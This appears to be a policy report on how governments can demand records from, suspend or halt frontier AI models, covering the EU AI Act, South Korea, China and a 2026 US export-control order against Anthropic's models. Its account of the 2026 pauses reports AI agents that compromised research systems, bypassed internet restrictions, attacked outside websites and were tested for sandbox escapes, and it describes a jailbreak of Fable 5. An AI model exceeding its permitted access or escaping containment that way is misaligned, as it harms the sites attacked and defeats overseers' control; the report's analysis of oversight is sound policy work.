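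Larkfield may not hold the only copies of the model. A cloud company might sell access to it from its own computers, or own the chips on which Larkfield trains. An official who can **bind cloud hosts and other holders** can still act if Larkfield refuses to cooperate, and can reach a foreign developer that rents American chips, though not one that uses its own data center. An order to a host has to identify the account or workload precisely, because a host often can't see what a customer is running. It should also protect the host from being sued for breaking its contract.

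Finally, a government must be able to **penalize defiance**, which here means continuing to do what an order forbids. Suppose Larkfield earns $5 million a day from the model. A two-week suspension would cost it $70 million in revenue, so it would rather defy the order and pay a single $1 million fine. A daily fine above $5 million would make defiance unprofitable if officials were certain to notice it. If they would catch secret use only one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $20 million a day. Inspections make detection more likely, so lower fines can work. A judge can also hold individual managers in contempt of court.

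### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once Larkfield publishes its weights, most of these powers lose much of their force. Its model has 10^12 parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the download takes:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Even an order on the day of release could come too late. Larkfield can remove its own copy, and large hosting sites can remove theirs, but people who have downloaded the model can run it on their own machines, pass it on, and train away its refusals. In 2023 somebody put Meta's LLaMA weights on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta started giving them to approved researchers.

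Anderljung and colleagues called this the proliferation problem and gave it as one reason to regulate models before release as well as after. O'Brien and colleagues considered their corrections largely unenforceable for open models. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open model for more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, he too said that weights can't be recalled once they are out.

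An order after an open release can still help. Many people would rather pay a hosting company than buy the machines to run a huge model, so a ban on hosting would remove the easiest way to use it, though it wouldn't affect a well-funded attacker much.

### Making an order lawful and correctable

Larkfield should receive written reasons with the order that identify the model, the limit it exceeded and the evidence, even if a dangerous test method has to stay in a secret annex. Otherwise Larkfield can't tell what to fix, and a judge can't tell whether the official had a good reason to act.

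A hearing can follow an emergency order if it is held quickly. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can order a company to stop distributing dangerous food if the company won't do so voluntarily, but must offer it a hearing within two days. An emergency order should also expire. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts at most 14 days, with one possible extension of the same length. Similar limits would suit emergency orders on frontier models, because they would let officials act on a first test but require them to justify a longer suspension.

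The order should also state what would end it. "When the model is safe" gives Larkfield nothing to aim at. A measurable condition might be 95% confidence that the pathogen result is below one in fifty. If no attempt in the new test succeeds, the number of attempts needed, n, is the smallest for which:

0.98^n < 0.05

That gives 149 attempts. If one attempt succeeds, Larkfield needs 236 in total. Tests with human novices could well take longer than 14 days, so a judge needs to be able to extend the order while they continue. In the meantime, the judge could restore access for low-risk customers.

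The table applies the powers and safeguards to the four stages of a model's life.

| Power or safeguard | In training | In internal use | Offered over the internet | Released with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and preserve records | Training logs and saved copies | Staff and agent activity | Customer activity too | Developer's and hosts' records only |
| Inspect and test | Test saved copies | Test the version staff use | Test with and without filters | Anyone can test a copy |
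| Order a fix | Change the training | Tighten access and monitoring | Add filters or retrain | Publish a safer version; old copies remain |
| Limit users or uses | Limit what the model can reach | Limit staff, tools or tasks | Admit approved customers only | Works only on hosted services |
| Suspend release | Blocks a later release | Blocks release but not internal use | Works within hours | Too late |
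| Stop internal use | Covers early trials by staff | Can work within hours | Needs a separate order | Stops the developer's staff only |
| Halt training | Can work within hours | Stops further training | Stops updates | Others can keep training their copies |
| Secure or delete weights | Include every saved copy | Usually few copies to find | Include cloud partners' copies | Misses private copies |
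| Bind hosts and others | Chip owner can cut off the run | Data-center owner can cut access | Cloud sellers must stop too | Known hosts can remove it |
| Penalize defiance | Developer | Developer | Developer and cloud sellers | Known holders only |
| Written reasons | Name the run | Name the forbidden tasks | Name the versions and customers | Name the files and hosts |
| Time limit | 14 days, then a judge | Same | Same | Same |
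| Hearing | Developer | Developer | Developer and major customers | Developer and hosts |
| Condition for lifting | Controls pass an outside test | Monitoring covers every permitted use | New test meets the limit | New test clears the files |

### The developers' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work in the summer of 2026, which gives some idea of what a government would order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how staff using an unreleased model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. An order restricting release would have had no effect because the model had no customers.

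On the day OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A container is a separate software environment in which a program runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

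OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on August 28, 39 days after the July shutdown. Smaller training runs and evaluations had continued under stricter controls, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved paused work to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI said that the pause "did not halt all research".

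After the breaches it disclosed on July 30, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also suspended training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

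OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training gained limited internet access on the 20th. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. A halt within hours is therefore realistic, but a government shouldn't assume an automatic switch will work.

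OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed work on October 1, but abandoned training of the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's figure of 11 days, counted from the incident. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt training to September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

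These pauses suggest that developers can stop frontier training for days or weeks and restart it without great difficulty. They also suggest that an order to "stop training" would be too crude, because OpenAI had to sort through many workloads, including some that it needed for repairs. An official could order everything risky to stop, exempt supervised safety work, and then approve the other workloads in groups.

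But because the pauses were voluntary, the companies chose what to exempt and when to resume. They may have accepted only the halts that did them little harm. The precautions also used resources that could have gone to other work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. O'Brien and colleagues had worried that a careful company would fall behind its rivals. In February, Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An order covering every domestic developer with a similar model would reduce the disadvantage to careful companies.

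Outsiders also had trouble telling who had stopped. In mid-August Anthropic was insisting it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but by the end of the month it had disclosed its own pauses. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had restarted training on October 1. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had found in an earlier review. A government order should require a report whenever work stops or resumes, and an outside check before a halt ends.

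### How much time a suspension buys

Suspending one model does less good if people can soon download another that is just as dangerous. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If Larkfield's model is the most capable in the world in December, an open model might match it in April.

The delay is shorter if officials act late. If the model has already been on sale for three months, a suspension causes a delay of only about one month. The four-month gap is also an estimate for general ability, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular skill such as making pathogens. A suspension might lengthen the gap slightly, because other developers could no longer train their models on the outputs of Larkfield's.

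Take the earlier example, in which a flagged model would cause an expected $2.5 billion of harm and suspension would cost $0.5 billion. Suppose both figures cover a year and accrue evenly, and that attackers switch to an equally dangerous open model after four months. The suspension is then useful only for those four months:

Harm prevented: $2.5 billion × 4/12 = about $833 million

Cost of suspension: $0.5 billion × 4/12 = about $167 million

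The suspension is still well worth it. Continuing it for the other eight months would cost another $333 million and prevent nothing. The gap between open and closed models therefore roughly limits how long it makes sense to suspend a model because of what it can help people do.

The limit doesn't apply when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. If Larkfield's agents keep breaking into other companies, stopping them prevents those attacks whatever anyone else releases. Another model with the same skills may not behave the same way.

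Opponents of suspension point out that foreign developers would keep working. On the day Altman postponed OpenAI's open model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K2. An American official could bar American companies from hosting such a model, but couldn't stop its developer from publishing it or people elsewhere from running it. This is a strong argument against a long suspension based only on a model's capabilities, but a weaker one against a two-week halt while Larkfield repairs its filters, since the halt would normally end well before an open rival caught up.

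Four months is more useful against hacking, which software fixes can often prevent, than against a pathogen. That is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, but it may be enough to get more DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences.

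## Laws in force that attach powers to notification: the European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union has more of these powers in force than any other Western government. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their largest models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information about a model, test it, order it withdrawn from the European market and fine the developer. South Korea has a weaker version of this system. China requires companies to file their AI services with the state, and in practice the filing works as an approval process.

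### One model through the EU AI Act

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to sell its model in Europe. The table shows how the Act would apply to the model at each stage. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the regulatory work.

| Step | What must be shown | Who decides | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 52) | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or similar capabilities | The developer notifies, or the Commission designates the model | Argue that the model poses no systemic risk, or ask for a reassessment six months after designation |
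| Safety duties (Article 55) | The model counts as posing a systemic risk | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Follow the code of practice or show another adequate way to comply |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | The Commission | Contest a fine for not answering |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | The AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives | Explain its own tests first, if the AI Office opens a dialogue |
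| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Offer commitments, reply before the decision, sue in the EU's General Court |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | The Commission | Reply to preliminary findings, then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine |

Larkfield would probably have to notify the Commission before its August run, but the notice doesn't start a waiting period, so Larkfield can train and release on schedule without hearing back.

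The notice brings the model under the safety duties in Article 55. Larkfield must test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The *Article 93* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples.

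The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the code of practice set their own criteria and send the AI Office a model report by about the time of release. The one-in-twenty pathogen result from November would therefore reach the AI Office in December, no sooner than it would reach the public in California, but the AI Office can act on it.

The AI Office would probably start by asking questions. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request any information it needs to check compliance, even without suspecting a breach. A request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office could therefore find out who the novices in Larkfield's test were and how a comparison group did. California's emergency office has no express power to demand that information.

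If a developer's answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can request the source code and access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software use the model directly) or other technical means. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

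*Article 93* lets the European Commission impose three kinds of measure on a developer. It can require the developer to meet its documentation duties. It can require measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text attaches no further condition to this.

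On a literal reading, then, the Commission needs more evidence to make Larkfield improve a filter than to take its model off the market. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In practice the Commission would want an evaluation before a withdrawal too, unless the danger was urgent.

Larkfield could avoid an order by making an offer during what the Act calls a structured dialogue. It might promise to bring the pathogen result below one in fifty within a month, and the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the settlements companies reach in EU competition cases. This option is probably the best feature of the procedure, because Larkfield knows its own filters and the result would be a measurable limit with legal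 force. SB 53 provides such a limit only if the developer volunteers one.

If there is no deal, the Commission follows a procedure taken from an EU regulation on product safety. It must state its exact reasons and normally give Larkfield at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case it can act first and hear Larkfield afterwards. Larkfield then has two months to sue, but the measure stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. Article 93 sets no expiry date, so it is mostly up to the developer to get a bad order ended.

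The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth, whatever the size of the company. If a quarter of Larkfield's revenue came from Europe, the maximum fine would equal about 44 days of European sales:

0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.25 = 43.8 days

Larkfield could therefore make money by refusing for more than six weeks to withdraw its model, if it expected only one fine. Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, contains no daily penalty. A large company would have to consider its reputation and the risk of a second fine, so open defiance seems unlikely. But the fine is better suited to punishing bad reporting than to stopping a profitable model.

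### What the Commission has done since August 2

The Commission was talking to developers before its powers began. On July 31 its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their models' attacks on other companies, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

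The first formal requests for information followed in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had reported them by August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so August 24 must be closer.

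The requests came in two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Those companies were asked for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

The companies probably had to answer the requests, even though Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 of the Act doesn't distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and it requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for. Mondaq also calls requests under the Act legally binding.

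Accounts also differ on who received them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade report, reports that as of mid-September the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (Boursorama, 2026), an AFP article from October, says they were.

The reporting duty had its first real use in OpenAI's incidents. Between May 11 and July 2, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers, as a message board. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

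The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so only the Commission can check whether it was filed without undue delay, as the Act requires. Cornelißen relays a press account that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5.

OpenAI had also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, it filed no formal report about a third case, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a distributor of software packages, in May. The AI Office knew of that attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging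 Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

On September 11, the day researchers published the RubyGems attack, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

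In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, met the scientific panel and confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The word "investigation" may overstate what has happened. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Anthropic nel mirino UE* cautioned that nobody had officially announced a formal proceeding, and Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi* reports that Virkkunen told Reuters she was still assessing the companies' answers.

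Coverage of these first months describes questions, talks and tests, but no orders against a model and no fines. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the powers are new and both companies had paused some of their riskiest work voluntarily. It is still unknown how the Commission would justify a withdrawal, or whether a court would uphold one.

The EU mostly uses separate documents for the two purposes of reporting. It wants companies to publish summaries of their training data so that copyright holders can use them, while safety reports go to the AI Office in confidence. Confidentiality keeps dangerous details from becoming public and lets the office ask for much more than a company would publish. It also means the public must trust that the office has read the reports and acted on them.

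### Models in testing and internal use

The biggest gap concerns unreleased models. Larkfield must notify the Commission about its model in the summer, but the Commission may have no power over it until December.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Under the preamble, a model doesn't count as being on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The measures in Article 93 have a similar limit. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. If only Larkfield's staff in California use the model, it hasn't been supplied in the EU and so can't be withdrawn.

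In September, after the incidents of 2026, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained that the law leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments because it covers neither development nor testing. Regnier disagreed. According to Boursorama, he holds that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market. Another official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out and had an effect in Europe, as happened at Hugging Face.

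The Commission's case is strongest for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved, and the safety duties clearly applied to that one. The case is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The exclusion in Article 2 has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and an escape hardly qualifies as one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as raising the question of whether the duties apply to unreleased models.

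Even if the Commission wins, it could act only after an agent had escaped and attacked somebody in Europe. It couldn't inspect the test environment beforehand, when an inspection might have prevented the attack. The simplest fix would be for the EU to apply Articles 91 and 92 to any model a developer has notified the Commission about, whether or not it is on the market.

A market order also wouldn't address some of these dangers. The agents that used DseWiki reached a European website from OpenAI's own systems, so a ban on selling their model in Europe wouldn't have stopped them. Withdrawing a model limits what European customers can do with it. To stop an attack from abroad, the Commission would need the developer to change how it tests, and would have to present this as a measure to reduce risk.

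### Staff, speed and foreign developers

The AI Office has few staff for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit in charge of the new powers had 36 people in July. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission was adding another 38 people, Fortune (2026) reported, and the scientific panel has 60 members who can advise. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

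The office has opened an anonymous channel for employees and contractors of AI developers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office also has a general complaints tool for the public, but it doesn't cover developers' duties for their models. A hospital that builds software on Larkfield's model could therefore complain about Larkfield, but a patient couldn't use the public tool to do so.

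The Act also gives the Commission no deadline for acting. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission did fine X €120 million under that law, but only two years after opening proceedings in December 2023. If a dangerous model is only about four months ahead of open models, a case that took two years would end long after a suspension had lost most of its value.

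Although a contested decision can take years, the Commission can evidently get results in days with a credible threat. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a feature of TikTok Lite that paid users to watch videos, because it feared the feature was addictive. TikTok withdrew the feature in Europe two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's commitment not to bring it back binding. The Digital Services Act expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no such power, although the urgent procedure might do much the same.

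Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and this limits the Commission further. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and that refusing a request for information is itself a finable offense. Stan also mentions American tariff threats, which mean that a large fine on an American company could cost European exporters more than it costs the company.

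Before August, the Commission could only ask Anthropic for access to its model Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials because the invitation came at short notice. ENISA got permission to test the model only after months of negotiation, during which the US government was restricting the model's distribution abroad. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

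The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access. If the developer refuses because its own government forbids it to share the model, a fine won't get the Commission access. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market. That would protect Europeans from misuse by local customers, but ENISA would know no more about what attackers elsewhere could do with it.

### South Korea

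South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires the developer of a very large model to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Under the implementing decree, these duties apply only to models that meet a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk with broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, Korean officials acknowledged that they knew of no model that met all three conditions.

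Under Article 40 the minister can demand documents or send investigators if a complaint arrives or a breach seems likely. If the investigation finds a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. The company can challenge the order under Korea's general law on administrative appeals and lawsuits.

The minister can give orders only if a company has broken the law, so a dangerous model isn't enough by itself. But reducing risk is one of the legal duties, so the minister could argue that a company whose model still helps novices with a pathogen in one attempt in twenty hasn't reduced the risk as Article 32 requires. Larkfield would answer that the Act doesn't specify how far the risk must be reduced, and a court would have to decide without a numerical threshold.

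The penalty is the weakest part. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Larkfield, which earns $5 million a day, makes that in about six minutes. The ministry has also promised to impose no fines for at least the first year, and during that time to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as when somebody has died.

The Korean law formally links reports to orders, but it backs those orders with only a small fine. In its first year, the law works mainly as a way to disclose information to the ministry. This is partly deliberate, since the government wants to build up a domestic AI industry and give companies time to learn the rules. The framework would be easy to strengthen because the Act already includes the reporting duty, the investigators and the orders, so the legislature would mostly have to raise the fine.

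### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Offering the service to the public triggers these duties, regardless of the size of the training run.

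In practice, Chinese officials expect a company to complete a separate filing for generative AI before it opens a chatbot to the public. The written rules look like notification, because the older rules on algorithms, which Article 17 refers to, give a company ten working days after launch to file. For the generative AI filing, the company sends its assessment and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews the material and can test the model before passing the filing to the national office. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the whole public only on August 31, when the first group of companies got clearance. If the authority does nothing, the company keeps waiting, as a chemical manufacturer does in the United States.

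Unlike the EU and Korea, China also has a numerical standard. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks and sets out how companies should test for them. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

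The last requirement is sensible because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. But the standard is mainly about content, including political content, and a model can answer up to one in twenty of the forbidden questions and still pass. Refusing a question is also different from being unable to help. This kind of test could miss Larkfield's problem, where a novice gets through several steps of a laboratory procedure by asking questions that each look harmless.

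Fixed tests make approval quick enough for large-scale use. The CAC reported 238 completed filings in 2024, or about one per working day, bringing the total to 302 by the end of that year. China's experience suggests that whether a licensing agency would be overwhelmed, as critics often predict, depends on what it tests. Checking a model's answers against a list takes far less work than finding out whether the model can help make a weapon or escape its controls.

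The CAC also has powers after launch. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. If a provider finds that its service has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct a fault. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

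A company that can't get its filing accepted has little protection. The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure of their own, and because the filing isn't formally a license, the company may never receive a refusal to challenge. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore run a powerful model internally without filing it, much as Larkfield can in Europe.

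The system does very little for transparency. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed the process, with each company's name and the date. Customers can use it to check that a chatbot is legal, but it doesn't include test results.

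## Acting without a reporting law: the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no reporting law like those of the EU, Korea or China, yet in June 2026 it took two frontier models off the market in a single evening. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep weapons, advanced chips and sensitive know-how from foreign buyers.

### Three days on the market

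Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and repairing software flaws.

Reports differ on whether the government supported the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. Both accounts could be true if government offices disagreed.

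Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own models. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. No reporting law produced this warning. SB 53 doesn't require a business partner to report a fault in someone else's model, and under its injury test, Anthropic generally wouldn't have had to report the jailbreak either.

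Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model.

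Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. According to Reuters, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published a log from a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 short messages. The script lost access at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

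### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Lutnick's letter cited the broad risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, as reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks also claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable.

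Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the bypass was, describing it as narrow and saying it had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company argued that nobody can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had made a similar case to officials before the letter came, but they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

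Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests several less capable models could find the same flaws, which supported the company on one point. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests within that margin.

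Many security specialists agreed. On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and dozens of others asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, later counted 126 signatures. The signatories thought the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They argued that defenders needed such tools and that Chinese open models were only months behind.

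SC Media also quoted two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security company, said the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

The published evidence favors Anthropic on whether the demonstrated results were unusual. It doesn't settle whether the order was justified, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a harmless demonstration doesn't rule out worse results from the same method. The government has published no evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Asked whether his bureau had done the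 analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, since a strong safeguard can still leave too much risk. But without a published finding, outsiders can't tell how much risk the government considered too much.

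### What export-control law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through public rules and lists. It can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward broader public restrictions.

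Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

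Lawyers disputed whether either ground covered what Anthropic was doing. Export rules apply to "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the letter required a license for every foreign person, including Canadians and Danes.

It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as an export, since customers never receive the model weights. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

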